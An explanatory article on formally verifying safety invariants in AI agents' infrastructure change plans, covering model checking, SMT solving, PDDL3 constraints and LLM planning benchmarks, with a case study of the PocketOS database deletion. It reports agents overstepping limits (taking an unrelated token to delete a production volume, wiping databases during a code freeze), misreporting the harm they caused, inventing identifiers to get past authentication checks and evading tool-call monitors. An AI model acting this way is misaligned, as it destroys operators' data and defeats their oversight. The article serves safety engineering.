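# Verifying safety invariants in infrastructure change plans made by AI agents

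## Plans, invariants and what verification establishes

An infrastructure change alters the servers, networks, databases or cloud accounts on which software runs. Examples include deploying a new version of a program, rerouting traffic, granting an account a permission and deleting a disk. Engineers have long automated such changes with scripts and dedicated tools, and they now also hand them to agents, which are language models that change real systems by calling tools, with or without a person approving each step. Formal verification of a change means proving mathematically, usually with a program, that specified conditions hold throughout the change. For example, the conditions might be that enough servers keep responding or that the database always has a backup.

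An agent acts by writing text, such as a shell command or a request to a cloud provider's API (application programming interface, the set of requests a service accepts from other programs). The software around the model runs the command or request and returns the result. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) describe a typical case. When a service slows down after a routine deployment, the agent looks up recent changes, queries logs and metrics, and proposes to switch a feature off or move traffic elsewhere. They characterise such a system's authority by its read-only tools, its write tools, and the gates it cannot bypass, such as policy checks and approvals. Their survey of work up to August 2026 found comparatively strong evidence for reading and diagnosis, but much less complete evidence for changing configurations. Write actions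 are also the ones that cause damage, as when a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database in 2026.

An agent can also write infrastructure as code, which means files that describe the wanted servers, networks and permissions, from which a tool computes the changes. *Terraform* (Howard, 2022) describes the tool of that name, which compares the files with its record of what already exists and lists what to create, update or destroy. If the files name a virtual machine that is already in the record, Terraform updates it or leaves it alone. A person can review the list before anything runs. Terraform sends each item to the cloud provider's API when it receives the command to apply. The files describe the desired result and omit the interim steps. Howard counts this as an advantage, and it is one for the person writing the files, but it also means that the files don't specify what the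 system should look like partway through the change.

### States, actions and invariants

Much of the vocabulary for plans goes back to *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971), which presented a robot planner. A state is the set of facts that a model records about the system at one moment. An action is one change, with a precondition (when it may run) and an effect (what it alters). A goal is a condition on the final state. A plan is a sequence of actions, possibly with branches, meant to take the system from its present state to one that meets the goal.

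In the STRIPS tradition, anything not listed among an action's effects is assumed to stay the same. This keeps descriptions short, but the assumption is false when a real command changes something its description omits. A frame condition makes the assumption explicit by stating what an action or plan must leave unchanged.

Take a plan with actions a₁ to aₙ. It produces the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, where s₀ is the present and each sᵢ results from running aᵢ in the state before it. The states strictly between the first and the last are intermediate states, which exist only while the change is under way. The goal constrains only sₙ. A safety invariant I is a condition that must hold everywhere:

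I(sᵢ) for every i from 0 to n.

The idea of a safety invariant comes from work on concurrent programs. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) separated safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. He defined an assertion as invariant if it is always true during execution. A plan needs a goal as well as invariants, because doing nothing preserves any invariant that holds at the start.

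An end-state check examines only the configuration that a plan leaves behind, much as partial correctness concerns only the state in which a program stops. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, recalls that Robert Floyd's 1967 method, from which his own grew, proved partial correctness, meaning that if a precondition holds when the program starts, the program can stop only in a state that satisfies a postcondition. This is enough for a program that computes a square root, since nobody uses the half-finished value, but people use a network throughout a change. Lamport also points out that partial correctness is itself an invariant of a special form, roughly "if the program has finished, the postcondition holds". Every intermediate state satisfies that invariant trivially, because the program has not finished.

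Some rules concern order, for example that an agent must authenticate before it reads data. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, expresses such rules in temporal logic, which adds operators like "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The invariant above becomes "always I", and the authentication rule becomes "always (if not authenticated, then no access)". When a rule depends on what happened earlier, the modeller can add a variable that records it, which turns the rule back into a condition on single states. A plan's specification is the formal statement of all the invariants and rules that apply to it.

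### Three servers and 1,680 plans

Suppose servers A, B and C share a website's traffic. At least two must serve at all times, and all three need a new version of their software. There are three kinds of action. *Drain* takes a serving server out of traffic. *Upgrade* installs the new version on a server that is out of traffic and has the old version. *Restore* puts a server that is out of traffic back in.

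Each of the three servers runs the old or new version and is either serving or drained, so it has four possible conditions and the system has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 states. The invariant depends only on how many servers are serving, which must be at least two. Four of the eight combinations of serving and drained servers meet this requirement, and each can occur with eight combinations of versions, so 32 states satisfy the invariant and 32 violate it.

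Two plans, with the number of servers in traffic after each step:

| State | One server at a time | Serving | Two servers at once | Serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | start | 3 | start | 3 |
| s₁ | drain A | 2 | drain A | 2 |
| s₂ | upgrade A | 2 | drain B | **1** |
| s₃ | restore A | 3 | upgrade A | **1** |
| s₄ | drain B | 2 | upgrade B | **1** |
| s₅ | upgrade B | 2 | restore A | 2 |
| s₆ | restore B | 3 | restore B | 3 |
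| s₇ | drain C | 2 | drain C | 2 |
| s₈ | upgrade C | 2 | upgrade C | 2 |
| s₉ | restore C | 3 | restore C | 3 |

Both plans use the same nine actions, satisfy every precondition, and end with three upgraded servers in traffic, so an end-state check cannot distinguish them. In s₂, s₃ and s₄ of the second plan, however, C handles all the site's traffic.

The bad plan is typical. Each of the three servers must be drained, upgraded and restored in that order, so the shortest plans have nine actions, which can be interleaved in 9!/(3!)³ = 1,680 ways. All 1,680 plans reach the goal, but the invariant holds only if each server finishes its three actions before the next one starts. Only six plans do this, one for each possible order of A, B and C. An agent that picked among the 1,680 plans at random would therefore almost always break the invariant.

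### Three techniques

**Model checking** uses an algorithm to explore every reachable state of a model and check whether a property ever fails. The model consists of states, one or more starting states, a relation that gives the possible next states of each state, and labels for the facts that hold in each. For the servers as described so far, with no further restriction on draining, a checker tries every action from the start, then every action from each state it has reached. After two steps it finds a violation and prints the path that led there, which is to drain A and then drain B. Such a path is called a counterexample. An engineer can read it, and an agent can use it to revise the plan. If *drain* has the added precondition that all three servers are serving, the checker reaches exactly the 32 good states, finds no violation and stops.

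The single fixed list of nine actions doesn't need model checking, because a simple loop can check its ten states. Model checking is useful when a plan branches, an action can fail halfway or several processes run at once, because one plan then has many possible histories. Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2015), in *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, report that engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, have used formal specification and model checking since 2011. They mainly used TLA+, a language Lamport designed for describing systems as state machines. Model checking gets harder as systems grow, because each extra server multiplies the number of states by four. Ten servers have about a million states, and twenty have about a trillion. Dantas and colleagues estimate that existing verified systems can handle language-model agents' plans of 5 to 30 actions.

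**SMT solving** (for "satisfiability modulo theories") checks a plan without listing states. An SMT solver is a program that determines whether any values make a logical formula over numbers, strings and similar data true. To check a plan, one writes a formula that describes the start, the effect of each step and a *violation* of the invariant. The solver then searches for values that make the formula true. Any values it finds are a counterexample. If it proves that none exist, the plan cannot violate the invariant under the formula's assumptions.

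Suppose servers A and B can each handle 100 requests a second and C only 60, and the servers in traffic must always have enough capacity for the load. With A or B out, the remaining capacity is 160. If the solver checks whether any load up to 170 exceeds the capacity at some point in the one-at-a-time plan, it can return a load of 165 just after A is drained. If the limit is lowered to 160, the formula has no solution, so no load up to that limit, whole or fractional, exceeds the capacity. Testing individual loads could not establish this. On some formulas, though, solvers run out of time or return "unknown".

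**Deductive proof** derives the property by logical rules, and software can check each step. The usual form comes from Tony Hoare, who built on Floyd's work in 1969. It has a precondition, a piece of program and a postcondition, and the claim is that if the precondition holds when the program starts, and the program finishes, the postcondition holds at the end. For the servers, the precondition could be that at least three are serving, the program drains one, and the postcondition is that at least two are serving. Proofs of single steps can be chained together as long as each postcondition implies the next precondition.

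Lamport reduced proving an invariant to two obligations. The first state must satisfy the invariant, and every step from a state that satisfies it must lead to another that does. Both are easy to prove with the guarded version of *drain*. Draining happens only when three servers are serving, so it leaves two. Upgrading does not change the count, and restoring raises it. The proof requires no list of states, and with the guard "at least three serve" it also works for three thousand servers.

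The second obligation covers *every* state that satisfies the condition, including states the system can never reach, so the proof can fail even when the system is safe. Lamport describes this problem under the name of inductive invariants. Suppose the operators replace the guard with a lock that *drain* can take only when it is free and that *restore* releases. The system is still safe, but "at least two serve" allows a state in which A is out and the lock is free. The proof fails because draining B from that state would break the invariant, even though the state never occurs. The solution is to prove a stronger invariant, that at least two servers serve *and* that all three serve whenever the lock is free. Finding the stronger invariant is usually the hard part of a deductive proof, and it amounts to explaining why the system is safe.

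### What a verdict is worth

A checker is sound if every plan it approves satisfies the property, and complete if it approves every plan that satisfies the property. An end-state check is unsound for the two-server rule because it approves all 1,680 plans, including 1,674 that break the rule. A checker that accepts only the order A, B, C, one at a time, is sound but incomplete because it rejects five other plans that satisfy the rule. A checker that rejects everything is also sound but incomplete. Unsoundness is the worse fault for safety, though people tend to find ways around a checker that keeps rejecting good plans. Dantas and colleagues found no existing approach for language-model agents that was sound and complete, scaled to realistic tasks, captured what the requirement meant and still let the agent do its job.

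A proof holds only for the system as modelled. The proof about the guarded *drain* covers three kinds of action. It does not cover B crashing while A is out, because servers in the model do not crash. If a crash action is added, the invariant fails, and the operators need either a fourth server or a weaker invariant. Some behaviour is harder to add to a model. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* reports that AWS engineers did not yet know a feasible way to model a real system so that tools could predict prolonged, severe slowdowns.

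The best evidence of how much the gap between model and system matters in practice comes from carefully verified software. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested three systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers. According to a passage from the paper that Faria (2017) posted to a mailing list on system safety, the bugs were in the specification, the auxiliary tools and the thin layer of code between the verified part and everything else. The researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols themselves in more than eight months of looking. A model of a cloud account built for a single change probably has more flaws in these surrounding parts than those systems did.

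The specification is one of those limits, because a plan can satisfy it and still do harm. In state s₃ of the one-at-a-time plan, server A serves traffic on the new version while B and C serve on the old one. If the new version stores data in a format that the old one cannot read, this is a fault, but the two-server rule does not forbid it. Adding a second invariant, that servers in traffic never run different versions, makes the upgrade impossible, because once A has the new version, it can return to traffic only beside old servers. The checker exposes this conflict between two reasonable requirements before anyone changes a server.

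The risk grows when a language model writes the specification. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. The output was well formed in 96.1% of cases but had the intended meaning in only 24.8%. Newer models may well do better, but this kind of error matters because a sound checker can pass an unsafe plan if the specification is wrong.

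### When to check

Separating planning from the supervision of execution is an old idea. In the robot system that Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) describe, STRIPS produced the plan and another program, PLANEX, supervised its execution. A check can run during planning, during execution, or between the two.

*While the plan is being made*, a planner can exclude any action that would break the invariant. If the planner is a language model, a checker can restrict what it generates so that it never writes a forbidden tool call. Agent-C, a system described by Dantas and colleagues, does this with an SMT solver and steers the model towards a permitted call.

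Once an agent has made a complete plan, a checker can examine all of it before anything runs, and rejecting a bad plan loses only time. Many agents do not make a complete plan. They choose each action after seeing the result of the last, so the only thing a checker can examine in advance is a general description of what the agent might do.

A runtime monitor can examine each action just before it runs and block it if it breaks a rule. This suits agents that improvise, and the monitor can check the current state of the system, but it does not account for later actions. Suppose a monitor enforces both invariants on the three servers, the two-server rule and the ban on mixed versions. It allows the agent to drain A and then upgrade it, since neither action breaks a rule. It then blocks returning A to traffic, which would mix versions, and draining B or C, which would leave only one server. No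 permitted action remains, so the site is stuck without its spare server even though the monitor enforced both rules correctly. Checking the whole task beforehand would have shown that no plan satisfies both rules, and A would not have been drained.

Blocking unsafe actions can also fail to produce useful work. In one study that Dantas and colleagues review, on agents handling customer transactions, a monitor stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents finished fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. They invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks and found other unsafe routes. The exact figures may not carry over to infrastructure, since they come from a single study in another domain.

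Checking early has the opposite weakness, because the system can change between the verdict and the action. A stale plan of this sort played a part in the AWS outage of October 2025. Other actors are the most common reason for such changes. For example, one agent may be upgrading software while another replaces security certificates, each draining one server at a time. Either plan is safe alone, but together they can take out A and B at the same moment. Lamport calls the missing condition interference freedom: a proof about one process must also show that no step of another process can make the proof's assertions false. A monitor shared by both agents would catch the conflict if it checked and acted in one indivisible step and every change passed through it. If checking and acting are separate steps, both agents may see three servers in traffic and go ahead. The second condition, known as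 complete mediation, fails as soon as an engineer, a script or a third agent holds a credential that works without the monitor.

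## A coding agent deletes a production database: PocketOS, 2026

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicle records. The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud provider, hosted the database. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day. He places the deletion on a Friday afternoon, one day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page gives the same date.

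### The deletion and the recovery

The agent was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes away from customers. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it set out to fix it by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at Railway, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. To do this it needed a token, a string of characters that an API accepts in place of a login. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains from the command line, and he did not know that it also allowed every other operation in Railway's API.

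The agent then used curl, a standard program for sending web requests, to send Railway a single `volumeDelete` command with a volume's identifier. Railway's API executed it immediately, without requiring confirmation. The volume held both the production data and the volume's own backups, so the command deleted both. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from PocketOS's customers, who had no record of who they were. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything. He restored a three-month-old backup and helped customers reconstruct newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

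Reports differ on whether the data was fully recovered. According to Techzine, data from the past few months "could not be fully recovered", which matches Crane's position on the Saturday. On 27 April, however, he posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back, a message that Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also says the customer has all its data again. Since the later statements from both sides agree, at least some data was almost certainly recovered, but the claim that the recovery was complete rests mainly on Railway's word.

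### Replit and Amazon

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted the production database of SaaStr, a community for entrepreneurs. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. A Replit spokesperson told IT Brew in *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* that the company restored the data from saved checkpoints, although the agent had told Lemkin this was impossible. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the incident offline with a test suite that shared a database with the live site, so that running the tests would wipe 1,206 records. Agents on five current models did this in about half of the sessions. No agent destroyed any records in 15 control sessions, where the tests used a temporary database. The models differed considerably, and one of them, GPT-5.6-luna,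 never wiped the records in 60 further runs.

The Amazon case is less certain. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a live system in December 2025, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A 13-hour interruption followed, according to a summary in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The story relied on four unnamed people, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon blamed user error, saying that a misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any tool. It said that the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one region, and it called the report of a second event "entirely false". Amazon did not dispute that AI tools were involved but called their involvement a coincidence. It has since required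 peer review for production access. Wang and colleagues could not reproduce the Kiro deletion, and they note that public reports of such cases omit most of what happened before the harmful command.

### Was the agent at fault, or the permissions?

The case against the agent is that, when it hit an obstacle in a small staging task, it looked for a credential nobody had given it and used it for an irreversible action, when it could have stopped and asked. Crane had also put safety rules in the project's configuration. When he asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given.

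This reply is weak evidence of why the agent acted, although much of the press coverage treated it as a confession. A language model composes such an explanation after the event, from the conversation, and agents often misreport what they did. In the replications by Wang and colleagues, the final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The rule that the PocketOS agent quoted against itself is also narrower than the reply suggests. It forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requests them. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, and a request to delete a disk is not a git command. The agent was right that the deletion went against the purpose of the rule, but a checker that enforced the rule as worded would have allowed the request.

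Other commentators blame the permissions. An article published by Mondaq lists four failures that had little to do with the model: a token with far too much authority, an API that required no confirmation, backups stored beside the data, and no human approval for irreversible commands. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) similarly concludes that instructions existed but nothing technical enforced the boundary around production. Crane spends most of his post on this argument. He calls system prompts, the standing instructions a vendor gives a model, "advisory, not enforcing".

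An earlier deletion at Railway supports him. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's support forum, that a database would not start because two volumes were attached at the same place. The customer tried to fix this with the same `volumeDelete` command, but deleted the wrong volume and lost production data. The post mentions no agent. A Railway employee replied that the API deleted volumes immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made through the dashboard, Railway's website for managing projects.

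Crane and Railway disagree about how narrowly a token's access could be limited. Crane writes that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that tokens could be limited to a workspace or to a single project and environment, but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right. As Abdelwahab describes them, the narrower tokens restrict which resources can be reached but not which operations are allowed. A token limited to staging would have protected the production volume, but a token for managing production domains could presumably still have deleted production volumes.

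The token's permissions explain why the request succeeded, but not why the agent sent it, and the token had caused no harm until an agent went looking for it. The best evidence on whether to fix the permissions or the agent comes from Wang and colleagues, who ran five models through 108 replications of agent incidents. Differences between the replications explained 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, while differences between the models explained 2%. In a subset of replications that had already proved harmful, harm still occurred in 67% to 80% of sessions when the user's message repeated the relevant rule. These were simulations, and the five models were of roughly similar strength, so the figures don't show that a better model would make no difference. A sixth model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did somewhat better than the other five. Still, the results suggest that anyone who wants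 a guarantee should look for it outside the model.

### Three candidate invariants

The agent improvised, so there was no complete plan to check in advance. Only one of its known steps, the deletion, did the damage, so a checker would not have needed to consider intermediate states, and each candidate invariant can be written as a precondition on `volumeDelete`. Whether a checker could have evaluated that precondition depends on which facts it needed and whether it could have obtained them.

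**A staging task alters only staging resources.** To check this frame condition, a checker needs to know which environment the task belongs to and which environments use the volume. The person or software that starts the task must supply the task's environment, because an agent that is confused about its environment might report the wrong one. The request did not show which environments used the volume, since it contained only an opaque identifier, but Railway keeps environments separate and so must hold some record of what belongs to each. A checker with permission to read that record could have looked up the volume and blocked the deletion. The agent, by its own account, skipped this lookup.

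If staging and production share a volume, the checker has to treat it as production, or it will allow the deletion because the volume is labeled "staging". The rule also has to constrain the agent's actions rather than the state of the database. Customers keep making bookings while the agent works, so a condition that production data never changes would fail within minutes even if the agent changed nothing.

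**No volume is deleted unless an independent backup exists.** The result of this check depends on how the modeller describes the deletion. If the only listed effect of `volumeDelete` is that the volume disappears, the backups survive in the model under the STRIPS convention, and the checker approves the request. Railway's public documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, so a careful modeller could have included that effect.

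Even then, the rule as worded might have allowed the deletion, because PocketOS did have a backup that survived, the three-month-old one. A useful version needs an age limit:

`volumeDelete(v)` may run only if some backup of v is stored outside v, is less than a day old, and can be restored.

The one-day limit is a business decision, and only a trial restore can show that the last condition holds. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" of all data, whether or not a customer sets up backups. A checker run by Railway might therefore have found a recent independent copy and approved the deletion, while a checker run by PocketOS with the same rule would have refused it because PocketOS did not know about those backups. Soteria, which a later section describes, is a system for proving whole plans and includes a formal backup rule.

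**No credential is used outside its purpose.** This rule would have stopped the request whether the volume belonged to staging or production, and checking it requires no knowledge of disks or backups. The checker needs only a list of credentials and the operations each is meant for, but no such list seems to have existed. Crane knew the token's purpose, but Railway's systems had it recorded as an account-wide token, which was allowed to delete volumes. PocketOS could have written the list itself, with an entry such as "this token: add domain, remove domain", but it would first have had to know that the token was in a file and needed restricting. A token that could perform only those two operations would have made the list unnecessary.

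The first of the three rules would have been the easiest for PocketOS to check, because software could already read the facts required.

### The route around the checker

The three rules can only help if the request reaches the checker, and Railway already had a safer route that the agent did not take. Its staged changes feature collects modifications to a project and shows the user a list of differences, much as Terraform does, and nothing takes effect until the user deploys them. Even if Railway had attached a verifier to this feature and proved that every approved set of changes satisfied all three invariants, the agent would still have deleted the volume, because its token worked at an older API endpoint that accepted commands directly. Crane writes that when he reported the deletion, Railway's chief executive answered that it "1000% shouldn't be possible", which was close to the truth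 for the dashboard but false for the API.

A checker inside Cursor, nearer to the agent, could have looked for `volumeDelete` in each shell command and blocked this request. But an agent can send the same request from a short Python program, or run a script with an uninformative name. Wang and colleagues found that with checks on tool calls, such as lists of permitted actions, agents caused harm in 2% to 5% of sessions, depending on the model. When the researchers changed the harmful action to a form that the check did not match, the range rose to between 10% and 43%.

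The system lacked complete mediation, and there are two ways to get closer to it. The operator can keep production credentials away from the agent and give them to a separate program that checks each request before forwarding it. Or the provider can build the rule into its API, which every request must pass through. Railway did the latter, and deletions through its API now wait 48 hours, as deletions through its dashboard already did. The delay applies to agents, scripts and people like antjanlaban. It doesn't enforce any of the three invariants. An agent with a staging task and a powerful token can still order the deletion of a production volume, but the owner has two days to notice and reverse it.

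## Planning languages and validators for plans from language models

A precondition on one command would have protected PocketOS's database. The three-server upgrade requires checking the sequence of actions, because whether draining a server is harmful depends on what came before it. To check a sequence, a program needs a description of what each action does. Automated planning, the branch of AI that grew out of work like STRIPS, has had a common language for such descriptions since 1998, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL).

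### A server upgrade in PDDL

A PDDL domain file lists the types of object, the facts that can hold about them, and the actions. A separate problem file names the actual objects, the initial state and the goal. Two of the three server actions look like this:

```
(:action drain
  :parameters (?s - server)
  :precondition (serving ?s)
  :effect (not (serving ?s)))

(:action upgrade
  :parameters (?s - server)
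  :precondition (and (not (serving ?s)) (not (upgraded ?s)))
  :effect (upgraded ?s))
```

The variable `?s` stands for any server, so these definitions work for any number of servers. In PDDL, a fact is false if the state does not contain it. The initial state contains `serving a`, `serving b` and `serving c`.

An effect adds facts to the state or deletes them. If add(a) and del(a) are the facts that action a adds and deletes, the state after s is

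s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a).

The formula builds in the STRIPS convention about unlisted effects: draining server A removes `serving a` and carries over everything else.

A planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal. It can search exhaustively, breadth-first, as a model checker does, but most practical planners estimate how far each state is from the goal and try the promising ones first. A validator's task is much easier because it only follows the single path given by a finished plan. For each action, it checks the precondition and applies the formula above, and at the end it checks the goal. The best-known validator is VAL, which Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox developed and the International Planning Competition adopted.

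Suppose an agent proposes to drain A and B, upgrade all three servers, and then restore A and B. The plan is missing a step to drain C before its upgrade.

| Action | Precondition | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| start | | serving: a, b, c |
| drain a | holds | serving: b, c |
| drain b | holds | serving: c |
| upgrade a | holds | serving: c; upgraded: a |
| upgrade b | holds | serving: c; upgraded: a, b |
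| upgrade c | **fails**, because c is serving | |

The validator stops at the fifth action and can report which precondition failed. It does not report that the site had only one server left in service after the second action, because neither file contains the two-server rule. If the agent revises the plan to restore A and B, then drain, upgrade and restore C, the validator accepts it.

### Invariants as trajectory constraints

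PDDL3, an extension that Alfonso Gerevini and Derek Long introduced in 2005, adds trajectory constraints, which are conditions on the whole sequence of states. The two-server rule becomes:

```
(:constraints
  (always (forall (?x ?y - server)
    (or (= ?x ?y) (serving ?x) (serving ?y)))))
```

The constraint requires at least one of any two different servers to be serving, so with three servers, no more than one can be out at a time. The word `always` makes this condition a safety invariant. Because the invariant is part of the planning problem, a planner must return only plans that satisfy it, and a validator can reject a plan that breaks it.

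The validator's report also matters to an agent that has to revise its plan. *SLoSa* (2026), a paper on small language models that plan for robots, describes a verifier that checks for safety violations only once it has a complete executable plan. Given the plan in the table, such a verifier would report only the failed precondition. The agent would have to fix that before learning about the two-server rule in the next round.

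The constraint `(sometime-before (upgraded c) (upgraded a))` means that C may have the new version only if A had it in an earlier state. An operator could use it to try the new version on A first. The order is easy to get backwards because the later event comes first in the formula. A `sometime-before` constraint can also be too weak. For example, the PocketOS deletion satisfies the rule "a backup exists sometime before the volume disappears", because the backups existed until the command that deleted them along with the volume. The rule needs `always` to require that the volume or a usable backup exists in every state.

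PDDL3 constraints describe states, so they cannot directly express a rule that one action must immediately follow another, as Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*. For example, to require a health check right after every upgrade, the modeller must define an extra fact such as `check-due`. Upgrading adds the fact, the health check deletes it, and every action except the health check requires it to be absent.

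Many planners accept only plain PDDL, so a tool must first translate the constraints into ordinary preconditions and effects. For the two-server rule, the translation can give `drain` the precondition that all three servers are serving, which is the guard from the earlier proof.

### Asking a planner for an unsafe plan

A validator checks one plan at a time. *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* (Shrinah and Eder, 2018) describes a way to check every plan for a given goal. The method is to add the negated safety property as a PDDL3 constraint and run a planner to look for a plan that reaches the goal and breaks the property. Any plan it finds is a counterexample. In the server example, the constraint would be that two servers are out of traffic together at some point. The planner can return the plan that upgrades two servers at once when `drain` is unguarded,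 but it finds no such plan with the guarded version.

Failing to find an unsafe plan proves that every plan is safe only if the search was exhaustive. Shrinah and Eder therefore use a planner with breadth-first search, which visits every reachable state. If a planner runs out of time or memory, or skips unpromising states, its failure to find an unsafe plan proves nothing. The goal must also be reachable, since otherwise there are no plans and "every plan is safe" is true but useless. Even a valid proof covers only one initial state and one goal. If a fourth server joins, or C is already out of traffic when the upgrade begins, the planner has to search again.

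The method includes the goal because checking without it raises false alarms. In one of Shrinah and Eder's examples, a diver must photograph an underwater cave, return to the surface and never run out of oxygen. When they checked the oxygen rule without the goal, both a planner and the model checker Spin found a violation. The diver takes one tank, enters the water and swims to the first location, which uses up the tank. No sound planner would return this sequence, because it doesn't reach the goal. Once they included the full goal and stopped the search when the diver reached it, neither tool found a violation. Shrinah and Eder worry that designers who try to remove such false alarms will restrict the model needlessly.

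For many agents, however, the alarm would be correct. An agent that improvises has no complete plan showing that it can get back, so it can swim into the cave with one tank. The goal-constrained result applies only to systems that carry out complete plans.

Shrinah and Eder also limit their guarantee to planners that never include superfluous steps, since such steps might break the rule without being needed for the goal. Language models do include superfluous steps. For example, *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) includes a plan by GPT-4 that takes six actions to rearrange some blocks when four would do. So each plan from a language model needs its own validation, even after the domain has passed its check.

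### How well language models plan

The PlanBench benchmark tests language models on problems like those in planning competitions. In Blocksworld, its best-known part, the model must produce a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks using a hand that holds one block at a time. A program validates the answers, so the scores don't depend on anyone's judgement. GPT-4 solved 34.3% of the 600 Blocksworld problems. It did better at judging whether a given plan would work and explaining any failure, but was right in only 58.6% of cases.

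In response to results like these, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a language model should only suggest plans, and that a set of critics should check them. For a PDDL problem, the main critic can be VAL. If a critic rejects a plan, the model receives feedback and tries again. The feedback can be a simple rejection, one error or a full list of errors. The loop ends when every critic that checks correctness accepts the plan.

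Such a system is as sound as its critics, because it returns only plans that pass their checks. Its completeness depends on the language model, since the system can't return a plan that the model never generates. With VAL as the critic and up to 15 rounds of feedback, the success rate rose to 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics, a domain about moving packages. It reached only about 10% in a version of Blocksworld with misleading names. Even there, every plan the system returned was correct according to the PDDL model.

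Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a language model should not be the critic that guarantees correctness. In one of their experiments, GPT-4 had to colour the nodes of a graph so that no two neighbours had the same colour. Having it criticise its own answers lowered its score, because it failed to recognise some correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones. Newer models are surely better at this, but an ordinary program can check a plan in a fraction of a second without making this kind of mistake.

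Having a model suggest plans and a validator reject them can never establish that no valid plan exists. This matters for infrastructure, where reasonable rules can conflict, as the two-server rule and the ban on mixed versions did. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, gave OpenAI's o1-preview 100 impossible Blocksworld problems. It recognised 27 as impossible and wrote a full, necessarily wrong plan for 54. A validator would reject all 54 plans but would not show that the problems were impossible, which an exhaustive planner could do. It would make sense for an agent's operator to run such a planner when the model's suggestions keep failing.

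Since then, models have become much better at planning. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new problems in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks and plans of more than a thousand steps. Each language model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and VAL checked the answers. The conventional planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. The researchers also replaced all names with random strings, which makes no difference to a conventional planner but removes any hints that the words could give a language model. The table includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, which they added in a revised edition.

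| Planner or model | Solved, of 360 | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Language models can now plan, but their plans still need a validator because the best model in the table failed on about a third of the problems, and nothing in a wrong plan marks it as wrong. Performance varied between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems about collecting spanners, but only 16 of 45 about coordinating planetary rovers, where the best conventional planner solved 34. Most infrastructure plans are much shorter than the plans required by the hardest of these problems, so current models probably make fewer errors on them.

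These problems contain no safety rules beyond the preconditions. When Huang and colleagues added a one-sentence rule to each problem, for example that no stack may ever be more than one block high, performance roughly halved across four reasoning models and four datasets.

Models do even worse when nobody states the rule. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on robot tasks whose dangers they had to infer. In one task, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Leaving it on the table would achieve the goal, but the safe plan is to put it in a drawer. Gemini 3 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for only 0.4% of the tasks, but about 28% of its plans were dangerous. A model's rate of safe success was almost exactly its rate of valid plans multiplied by its rate of avoiding danger.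 Among open models, the rate of valid plans rose from 0.4% for the weakest to 99.3% for the strongest, but the rate of avoiding danger stayed between 38% and 57%.

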